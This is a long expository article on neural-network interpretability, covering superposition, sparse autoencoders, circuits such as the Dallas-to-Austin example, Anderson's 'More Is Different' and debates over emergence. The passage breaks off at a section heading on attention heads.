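# Compositional features across layers and whether more is different in large neural networks

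## Features, layers and what "more is different" means

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using other numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the last layer's output is useful. For a large language model, that output is a prediction of the next token, a word or a fragment of one.

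Later layers work on what earlier layers have computed, so they can respond to more complicated properties of the input. Researchers call this composition. Composition clearly gives a network more to work with, but it is much harder to tell whether enough of it ever produces something different in kind. The slogan for that question comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's paper *More Is Different* (1972). People who now use the slogan about AI mean at least three separate things by it, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

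### One prompt, followed through the layers

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this prompt as its first worked example. A person would go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, even though the prompt doesn't mention Texas. The network might do the same, or it might have stored "Austin" as the word that follows "Dallas" and "capital".

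The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The vectors inside a network as it runs are its activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Claude is a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of it, each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, with a few hundred dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from the stream (it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights), does its own computation, and adds its result back in. After $L$ layers the stream at a position is therefore just a sum:

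$$x_L = x_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's initial vector and $\Delta_i$ is what layer $i$ adds. A final matrix converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. Its heads run in parallel, and each reads from the stream at one token and writes into the stream at another. An MLP layer works within a single position, using simple units called neurons. The Dallas prompt needs both kinds of layer. The model makes its prediction at the last word, "is", where the stream initially contains nothing about Dallas. An MLP layer cannot read from earlier positions, so attention has to bring the information over.

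Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes its negative. Layer 30 can therefore directly read what layer 3 wrote. Elhage and colleagues compute the strength of such a connection by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights. The drawback is that the stream gets crowded, since an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written into the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

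### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. If Claude has a "Texas" feature, then a direction in the stream represents Texas, and the feature is active when the stream's vector has a large component in that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) writes the representation as a weighted sum, $a_1 W_1 + a_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength. Only this sum has to be linear, and working out whether Texas is relevant to a sentence may first take any amount of nonlinear computation. Researchers have found features ranging from curve detectors in image models to dog-head detectors and units for particular famous people. When a network computes a feature from others in earlier layers, those are its sub-features,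 as "Dallas" is for "Texas" here.

The definition of "feature" is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and adopted one only provisionally, and Lindsey and colleagues still called the notion fuzzy in 2025. In practice, "the model has a Texas feature" is the hypothesis that the network's activations extend along a particular direction when Texas is relevant, and that pushing them along it has the expected effects.

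In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between the features. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover all five. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was usually absent, the networks stored more than two.

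Plane geometry shows how this can work. Suppose five arrows of length one are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and each stands for a feature. When one feature is on, measuring how far the resulting vector extends along each arrow gives 1 for the correct arrow, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero, using the nonlinear function ReLU, leaves only the correct feature. But the method fails when two features that are not neighbours are on together. Each then gives a reading of 0.19, which the subtraction removes, while the unused feature between them gives 0.62 and remains. The arrangement therefore works as long as the features rarely occur together. Many properties of text are rare enough for this, since few sentences have anything to do with Texas, and fewer still with both Texas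 and some other given subject.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of what they found in toy networks would carry over to language models. Still, superposition would explain why most neurons in real models respond to several unrelated things.

### Recovering the features

If a single neuron takes part in many features, a researcher who wants the features has to look for directions instead. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network whose training teaches it to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Given an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes a strength for every entry $i$ in its dictionary,

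$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i)$$

and then rebuilds the vector from the entries that came out above zero:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

Training looks for weights that make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Training determines which features the autoencoder finds. People or other models then label each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

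The largest of the three dictionaries had 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The best-known entry is active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

Reconstructions from the features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% lay outside the features. About 65% of the 34 million entries were "dead", meaning that they stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues also said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features match the computation the model performs. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, one reader worried about the labels. People name a feature after its strongest examples, but most of the time that the bridge feature is active, the text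 has nothing to do with the bridge. This matters for composition because the sum that later layers read includes a feature's weak activations as well as its strong ones.

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features caused other features and the output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt contains the steps a person would take. "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promote the answer "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut that skips the "Texas" step at the same time.

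They then intervened on the model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital". When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That last result is hard to explain unless the state is an intermediate step. But this prompt is one of the successes, and the researchers roughly estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

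### Anderson's argument

On the picture so far, a network is a sum of many features, each computed from simpler ones. Anderson's "More Is Different" explains why someone can be entirely right about the parts and still know little about the whole.

Anderson was arguing against an attitude among physicists that particle physics is the only fundamental science and everything else applies its results. He wrote that he fully accepted reductionism. All ordinary matter obeys the same electrodynamics and quantum theory, whatever its size. But he denied the converse, which he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who can reduce everything to simple laws can also start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Chemistry obeys the laws of many-body physics, and cell biology obeys those of molecular biology, yet new properties appear at each level, and people have to invent new laws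 and concepts to describe them.

Anderson's proposed mechanism was broken symmetry, which he explained using several molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so the molecule ought to have an electric dipole, a negative end and a positive end. But the laws that govern it treat the pyramid and its inverted form alike, and in quantum mechanics a state that does not change over time must have the same symmetry as the laws. The nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side about 30 billion times a second, and the only unchanging state is an equal mixture of both pyramids, which has no dipole.

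Heavier molecules invert, or turn inside out, more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide has twice the mass of ammonia and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate, although theory guarantees that it eventually would. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never inverts in practice. Every sugar molecule that a living organism makes twists in the same direction, and chemists have to take the twist as given and ignore the symmetry. In Anderson's words, the symmetry laws are "not repealed, but broken". In many crystals each unit cell has a dipole, and the crystal is so large that no thermal or quantum force could reverse it within the age of the universe.

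The inversion rate keeps falling along that row without any new ingredient, and at some point a different description becomes the only sensible one. Anderson also describes phase transitions as sharp, but mathematically so only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

His evidence that nobody could have worked all this out from the bottom up is mostly historical. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. The delay could instead be due to the limits of physicists or their computers, and the essay doesn't fully rule this out. It does contain a more specific challenge, which is to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without ever using the idea of a pyramid, a shape that no stationary state of the molecule has.

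Anderson also acknowledged that there might be no useful parallel between complexity in many-body physics and complexity in biology or culture, except that the whole is nearly impossible to build up from its parts but can be fruitful to take apart. Almost two decades later, in *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) warned against premature attempts at a general theory of complexity.

The argument only partly fits neural networks. A network's "fundamental laws" are its weights and some arithmetic, which whoever owns the model knows exactly. Reproducing its behaviour from these laws is trivial because one can just run the model, whereas this was never trivial for a crystal. But running the model on a prompt only shows what it does on that prompt. It doesn't reveal an intermediate idea, like the pyramid, that would let someone predict what the model will do on the next thousand prompts without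 running them.

### The phrase moves to AI

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, brought Anderson's phrase into AI safety with his 2022 series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*. He already had the main idea a year earlier. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) complained that a long report on large general-purpose models had identified emergence as a central theme without following it to its conclusions. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) started from Anderson and collected parallels from other fields. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but a lot of it packed densely produces a nuclear reaction. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by a quantitative increase, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes.

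Steinhardt makes four claims across the series. First, machine learning has changed qualitatively with scale before and will again. Second, thought experiments should be used alongside existing systems and humans to predict what future systems will be like. Third, future systems will fail in strange ways that no current system shows, perhaps too quickly for anyone to wait and see. Fourth, however, findings from well-chosen experiments on today's models generalise surprisingly far. If Steinhardt is right about the fourth claim, more is different in some respects and much the same in others, and researchers need to find out which.

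Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues used "emergent" to describe an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, which became the word's best-known use in the field. According to the survey *Emergence* (2025), they too cited Anderson for their general definition. "Larger" can mean more weights, more training data or more computing power used in training, all of which are called scale. Much of the later writing used "emergence" to mean a sudden jump in performance on a benchmark.

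### A stricter test

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think this use of the word has lost what made Anderson's idea valuable. For them, the minimum sign of emergence is a coarse-graining that shortens the description of a system and remains predictive. To coarse-grain is to replace many small-scale variables with a few large-scale ones. Their standard example is a fluid. Molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every particle, whereas fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and predicts the fluid's behavior without reference to molecules. The example doesn't require any abrupt change, so a jump is not necessary for emergence. It isn't sufficient either, because performance can jump while the best description of the system stays the same.

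They list five conditions and apply the term when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: as generic components multiply, a new internal organisation arises that permits a new and economical description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and here too the new organisation permits a new description.
- Compression: the system itself uses compressed internal representations and becomes more accurate or efficient by doing so.
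- Novel bases: the system discovers an internal "alphabet" in which it encodes the regularities of its data.
- Generalization: capabilities that arose from one task serve for different tasks.

Requiring only "at least some" of the conditions is lenient. The fifth on its own sounds like something test scores could establish, which would be inconsistent with the rest of their argument. The list makes more sense as a set of places to look for the coarse-grained description, which they require in every case.

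As an example of compression, they discuss a transformer that was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board, for reasons unrelated to scale. They rate the case as only possible, because a later study described the representation as a large bag of heuristics and because they saw only weak evidence that it drives the network's predictions.

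Trained systems face a higher bar for emergence in this scheme because their complexity may come from their training data, a problem that does not arise in Anderson's physics. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. In knowledge-out systems, complex structure comes from simple interactions among simple, near-identical parts. For example, many silicon and oxygen atoms together form quartz, which is piezoelectric (it turns pressure into voltage), though no one designed or selected it for that. Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, draw their structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every weight of a language model against an enormous body of human writing, so the model's complicated behaviour may come from complexity already in that text.

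Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a language model has emergent properties. Researchers have to look inside the model and identify both the small-scale mechanism and the large-scale property that arises from it. Biologists can do this for a flock of birds, where each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' heading and stays close, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. Krakauer and colleagues also argue that, in the extreme case, a network that had absorbed every detail of the world would need no coarse-grained model of anything, and that the closer language comes to containing all those details, the weaker any claim of emergence gets.

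The Dallas circuit is a small example of what they ask for. Many cities are in Texas. If the answer depended on the city only through the state, one could predict it without knowing the city, and "state" would be a coarse-grained variable that the network itself uses. The swap to Sacramento suggests that this is roughly what happens. But the answer also depends on the city directly, through the shortcut, so the coarse description is incomplete. It also covers only one variable in one prompt, which is far from a shorter description of the whole model.

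Krakauer and colleagues concede that there is no single accepted definition of emergence. Someone worried about safety could fairly reply to theirs that if a new model can suddenly do something dangerous, it matters little whether anything inside it has reorganised. Steinhardt's concern still holds even if "emergence" is the wrong word for it, because it addresses a different question.

### Three questions

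One question is whether larger models show new behaviour, meaning an ability that smaller ones lack. Researchers can answer it by comparing the outputs of models of different scale. In the running example, they would check which models correctly complete the Dallas prompt and others like it.

A separate question is whether the network has new organisation, meaning an internal structure that allows a shorter description of the network that still predicts what it does. This test, from Krakauer and colleagues, requires looking inside the network. The answer may or may not depend on scale.

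"More is different" can also mean that part-by-part explanation fails, which applies Anderson's argument against the constructionist hypothesis to networks. A network's weights determine its output, so the question is whether researchers who know the features and circuits can predict the whole network's behavior in practice.

The answers can differ even for an ordinary computer program. Krakauer and colleagues mention a program that works only when complete and still lacks its final control loop. If its job is to add up columns of figures, and the missing loop moves it to the next row, it fails on almost every column. Once a programmer adds the loop, it gets them all right. This behaviour is new, and it appears as suddenly as any jump in a benchmark score. But nothing inside the program has reorganised, since every other line does what it did before. Part-by-part explanation also works, because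 anyone who could read the code could have predicted what the loop would do.

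## How a layer builds new features from the ones below it

Whether anyone can predict a network from its parts depends on how the parts combine, and a single neuron is the simplest case. It multiplies each activation it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

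### A neuron as a logic gate

Suppose the layer below has features for a wheel, a window and a car body, each equal to 1 if the part is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. A neuron with all three weights at 1 and a bias of −2 computes

$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{wheel} + \text{window} + \text{body} - 2)$$

With all three parts present, the sum is 3 and the neuron outputs 1. With two parts, the total is exactly zero. With fewer it is negative, which ReLU turns into zero. So the neuron is an AND gate, and its bias sets how many parts it needs:

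| Parts present | Output at bias −2 | Output at bias −1 | Output at bias 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At a bias of 0, any one part switches the neuron on. This is only roughly an OR, because a true OR would output 1 whether one part or three were present. A second neuron can fix this. If $s$ is the number of parts present, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ is 0 when $s$ is 0 and 1 when $s$ is 1 or more.

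Real activations are rarely zeros and ones. If the wheel feature can reach a strength of 3, a very clear wheel with no window or body gives 3 − 2 = 1, the same output as a whole car. Whether the neuron acts as an AND gate therefore depends on the range of inputs the layer below produces, so someone who reads its weights needs to know that range too.

None of this would work without ReLU. If two layers only multiply and add, the second one computes

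$$W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)\,x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

which is a single layer with the matrix $W_2 W_1$. A hundred such layers collapse in the same way. And one linear layer can't compute the car neuron's AND. To output 0 for an empty picture, its bias has to be 0. To output 0 for a wheel alone, its weight on "wheel" has to be 0 as well, and the same goes for the other two parts. But then it outputs 0 for a whole car. A linear layer can form sums and differences of features, but a later layer could have taken the same sums directly from the original inputs.

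### Cars and dog heads in an image model

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a car neuron of roughly this kind in a real network, InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Every neuron they studied computes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, then applies ReLU. The main difference from the toy version is that each neuron covers a small patch of the image and has separate weights for each position in the patch.

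The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of numbers, 5 by 5 in one example. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position, it excites the later neuron if the number there is positive and inhibits it if the number is negative. The car neuron, in a mid-to-late layer, responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. The toy neuron would also respond to wheels on top of windows.

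The dog-head circuit is more elaborate and spans four layers. InceptionV1 has to tell about a hundred kinds of dog apart, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Over three layers, it has one pathway for heads that face left and a mirrored one for heads that face right. The weights respect the geometry, so that a "head with neck" neuron responds to a head only on the correct side. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, and afterwards other neurons respond to either of them. With 0 and 1 as inputs, a minimal version is

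$$\text{head} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{left} - \text{right}) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{right} - \text{left})$$

This gives 1 if the head faces left or right and 0 if both detectors fire at once, which is an exclusive OR. Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some properties of this kind. They were surprised that training produced this circuit, since a cruder network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They also mention that parts of a head influence the final detectors more directly, without going through either pathway.

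The researchers tested these interpretations most thoroughly on a simpler case, the neurons that detect curves. They generated images that maximise a neuron's output and got curves. They looked at the photographs that activate it most, drew artificial curves, and rotated pictures to check that the neuron for the next orientation took over. They read the algorithm off the weights and checked that later neurons use the output in ways that make sense for curves. Finally, they set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They concede that a neuron might still respond to some rare stimulus that they missed.

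The evidence for the dog-head circuit is weaker. It consists of generated images, photographs and a reading of the weights, and "Zoom In" leaves the test of editing those weights to a future article. The car circuit shows why the method gets harder deeper in the network. The layer after the car neuron has no pure car neuron, and the car feature is spread across several neurons that respond mostly to dogs. This is called superposition, and it makes single weights much less informative. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

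### The same step in language models

A neuron in a language model's MLP layer does the same kind of sum, often with a smoother function in place of ReLU. But most of these neurons have several meanings, so the natural unit is usually a group of them. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) looked for groups that fire together in three open models, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They put the MLP activations for many tokens into a matrix and approximated it as a product of two smaller ones. One lists a few hundred sparse groups of neurons, and the other records how strongly each group activates on each token.

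Related features shared neurons. The days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each day also has its own neurons that raise or lower the scores of specific words. When Shafran and colleagues amplified a group's output while the model was writing, the text moved towards the group's concept, and this worked better on average than using features from published sparse autoencoders. They also applied the factorisation to its own results, which merged groups for JavaScript and Python into a broader one for programming. This merging is OR-like composition, but it describes overlap within one layer and doesn't show that a later layer computes "programming" from the narrower features.

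Researchers normally train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, so studying what happens between layers requires matching features from different dictionaries. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer model from 2019, in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. Each layer's dictionary had 24,576 entries. They ran ten million tokens through the model and compared every entry with every entry in the next layer, about six billion pairs.

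Many features pass from one layer to the next. For example, one for panic and anxiety has a close match in each of the first six layers. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. A person chose this cut-off by judging when pairs of labels meant the same thing. By this standard, more than half of the features at each layer are new, and more than half have no match in the next. Both figures rise to about 80% in the later layers.

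The features' disappearance is puzzling because what one layer writes into the residual stream should stay there until another layer cancels it. The missing features could have been in the part of the activations that the next autoencoder fails to reconstruct, but Balcells and colleagues saw no sign of them there. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. If so, some of the turnover arises because two separately trained dictionaries divide up similar activations differently, and 80% is not a good estimate of how much each layer rebuilds.

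The researchers looked for logic gates using two measures. Necessity is how often the earlier feature was active when the later one was, and sufficiency is how often the later one was active when the earlier one was. If two earlier features each have a necessity of at least 0.999 for a later feature, the later one looks like an AND of the two. For instance, a feature for mentions of Estonia almost never fired unless two features in the layer before were both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. If the earlier features have high sufficiency instead, the later one looks like an OR. A feature for the word "Life" fired whenever either of two earlier features did, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

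These are weaker than the gates in the table above. High necessity shows that the Estonia feature needs both inputs, but not that it fires whenever it gets both, as an AND gate would. High sufficiency doesn't rule out other triggers. One of the Estonia feature's two inputs is already mostly about Estonia, so it's unclear how much the other adds. The labels come from GPT-3.5, which Balcells and colleagues found was often inaccurate. When they set earlier features to zero, the size of the change in later features was only weakly related to the correlation between them. They recommend treating their map as mainly correlational. Attribution graphs trace causes more directly, but only for one prompt at a time.

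If later features are combinations of earlier ones, describing them should take more words on average. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, measured this with a small artificial language for labelling features. A label can use exact strings, words in any grammatical form, categories such as colours, and contexts such as politics, alone or in combination, as in "a political title followed by a surname". GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 1,000 features per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, based on the ten passages that activated the feature most.

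In both models, the average number of components in a label grew with depth. Labels with only one component became less common, and categories replaced particular words. This fits with a smaller observation by Balcells and colleagues that some features get narrower with depth. For example, a feature for "evidence" in courts, economics and science leads, two layers later, to one for evidence in court. Later layers seem both to add conditions, which makes features narrower and their labels longer, and to pool several words into a category, which makes features more abstract.

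A label may also be long because its entry mixes unrelated concepts. Boggust and colleagues note that the labels of such entries are often incoherent lists. If later layers have more of these entries, their labels would get longer even if the features were no more sophisticated. The labels are also unstable. In a small test on GPT-2 small, different samples of a feature's activating text produced the same label only about a third of the time. Averaging over 1,000 features should remove random errors of this kind, but it wouldn't help if features in deep layers are systematically harder to label.

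### Finding a feature before the network has built it

Another common way to test where a feature first appears is to train a linear probe, a weighted sum of one layer's activations that predicts whether some property is present. But a probe for "dog head" can work well on a layer that has no dog-head feature, as *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains. Just before an image model computes "dog head", it already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and the probe can combine these to predict a dog head very accurately.

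The car example shows exactly what happens. Take the layer below the car neuron, which has only "wheel", "window" and "body", and train a probe on it. A good solution is

$$p = \text{wheel} + \text{window} + \text{body}, \qquad \text{answer "car" if } p > 2.5$$

The probe is right every time, because $p$ is 3 for a whole car and at most 2 for anything else. But the layer has no car feature. The probe computes the AND itself when it applies its threshold of 2.5.

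Pushing the activations along the probe's direction gives the same misleading answer in this case. If a researcher starts from an empty picture and adds 1 to each of the three features, the car neuron in the next layer outputs 1, as if the researcher had switched on a car feature. Incomplete cars are a better test. For a picture with only a wheel and a window, the probe's score is 2, two thirds of its value for a whole car, while the car neuron outputs 0. The weights also show that the probe is misleading here, since nothing before the car neuron compares the total with a threshold. Olah argues more broadly that much of a network's computation correlates with any plausible hypothesis about it, so a researcher who starts from a hypothesis will usually find support for it. He takes this as a reason to work upwards from features and weights.

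Someone using a probe can therefore conclude that a feature forms a layer or more before it actually does. This mistake is much harder to notice in a language model with features in superposition, where nobody has a complete list of the sub-features.

### What addition leaves out

So far this report has described a layer's content as a collection of features, each present to some degree, but that can leave out how the features relate. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses the example of a duck sitting on a capybara. If a network represents this scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, it represents a capybara sitting on a duck the same way. With $x = (1, 0)$ for the duck and $y = (0, 1)$ for the capybara, both sums are $(1, 1)$.

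The network can record which animal is on top by treating the two positions differently. If it doubles the vector for whichever animal is underneath, the first scene becomes $x + 2y = (1, 2)$ and the second $y + 2x = (2, 1)$. This is a poor method, because $(1, 2)$ could also mean a faint duck and a vivid capybara in no particular arrangement. Wattenberg and Viégas survey three broad families of better methods.

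The first uses matrices. The network multiplies the two vectors by different fixed matrices before it adds them:

$$r = Ax + By$$

For instance, $A$ could copy its input into the first two of four coordinates and $B$ into the last two. The duck on the capybara is then $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ and the reverse is $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. A real network doesn't need separate coordinates, because if $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a space with many dimensions, $Av$ and $Bv$ are nearly at right angles for any feature direction $v$. A later layer can then detect a duck on top by measuring how far $r$ extends along $A$ times the duck direction. The position-specific weights in InceptionV1's car circuit work on the same principle, because a wheel at the bottom of the patch goes through different weights from a wheel at the top. Attention layers do something similar when they bring in information from other tokens.

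A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would list $Av$ and $Bv$ as two unrelated features, although both mean "duck". Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. They imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one, so that toxicity in the current word has one direction and toxicity in the previous word has another. A probe trained on text whose final words are harmless could find only the second direction. It would predict toxic text well, but subtracting its direction would leave the current word's toxicity in place. This is their hypothetical explanation for reports that the best direction for predicting a behaviour often differs from the best one for controlling it.

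The second family uses tensors, which here just means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other:

$$xy^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad yx^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The order is visible again, and anyone who knows $y$ can recover $x$ by multiplying $xy^T$ by $y$. But vectors of length $n$ give $n^2$ numbers, so proposals in this family squeeze the result back into $n$ dimensions, which makes the recovery approximate. There are also many more possible features, since 10,000 features form 100 million ordered pairs, each with its own direction. Most of these pairs are too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas call such undiscovered structure dark matter. When they wrote, the evidence that real networks combine features this way was mixed. A study of the image-and-text model CLIP was largely negative,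 while another study found some signs of it in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model.

In the third family, the relationship is between tokens. One token's vector can contain a pointer to another token's position, or two tokens can carry the same identifier, much as two tables in a database share a key. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had proposed the identifier version in 2023, based on experiments with language models. This family poses a more serious problem for finding features, because an identifier only has to match its partner and differ from the others. It could therefore be effectively random from one text to the next, and a dictionary would yield nothing to label.

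All three matter for explaining a network part by part. Someone could have a perfect list of the active features and still not know which animal was on top.

### How language models keep track of what belongs to what

Researchers have tested the third family the most since then. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by questions such as "What does Tim love?" Earlier work had suggested that models identify the position of the relevant clause, here the fourth, and retrieve the answer from that position.

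They compared this with two alternatives by transplanting activations. Suppose that in a second text Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers take the vector at the last token of this text, from just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it in the same place in the first text. If the vector contains a position ("second clause"), the model should answer "jam". If it contains the name from the question, the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the first text. If it contains a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie". Each mechanism would therefore produce a different answer, and none would produce "tea", the correct answer to the original question.

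All nine models, which came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed a mixture of mechanisms. With 20 clauses in the list, position dominated near the beginning and the end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour, and the other two mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. The direct pointer is needed because attention only works backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so its representation of "Tim" can't contain any information about the tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model first has to find a pointer to "Tim" somewhere else.

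Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a simple model from only these three mechanisms, and its next-token probabilities were in 95% agreement with the language model's. So for this narrow task, the three mechanisms provide the kind of coarse-graining that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) tests Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on generated passages that state several facts about each person. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The paper finds that both models represent such facts in something like a grid. In the middle layers, the vector at "Berlin" contains one number indicating that Jose is the second person mentioned and another indicating that "lives in" is the second relation. A linear method needs only two to five dimensions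 to read both numbers.

Dai and colleagues also intervened, which matters because a linear readout alone could be another case of the probe trap. When they moved a city's vector around inside this small subspace, the city's score as an answer was highest while the vector was in its own cell of the grid. Shifting the relation number raised the score of the answer for the next relation and lowered that of the original answer. Disturbing a random subspace by a similar amount had little effect. The result also makes the worry about random identifiers less pressing, because these identifiers have an order and a linear method can find them. The researchers used automatically generated passages and controlled the order of people and relations, so it isn't clear how tidy the grid is in ordinary prose.

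*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model represents family relationships separately from names. The model might store "has mother Alice" as an attribute of Eve, or it might store the shape of the family tree without names and then attach the names to it. The researchers built a composite set of activations for which the first account predicts that Eve's mother is Daisy and the second predicts that she is Alice. Gemma-3-27B recovered Alice, as the second account predicts.

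Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that small networks trained from scratch can form identifiers without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. One task used sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the right answer is "tall". The real tokens were arbitrary and the pairings changed every time, so a network couldn't memorise who was tall. To test for identifiers, they swapped the two identifiers inside the network and counted how often the answer switched. It switched every time in both a transformer and a plain stack of MLP layers with no attention.

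The variety of the training data made much more difference. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the answer switched 23% of the time. In a related task, the network saw a pattern such as "A B A" or "A B B" and had to continue a second example in the same way. Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each token always played the same role, so a network could go by the token and ignore the pattern. These networks scored almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but swapping the roles inside them had almost no effect on their answers. When the researchers reversed the tokens' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed, although their earlier scores had looked the same as those of networks that had learned the pattern.

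The MLP stack receives all the tokens at once and has separate weights for each position, so it could use the matrix method from its first layer. Li and Webb say they don't yet know which method it actually uses.

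## What stacked layers can do that one layer cannot

The output of an attention head in one layer can change where a head in a later layer attends, so the two together can do something neither can do alone. The smallest well-understood example is the induction head, a circuit that continues repeated text. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once in a story, the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

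### What one attention head can do

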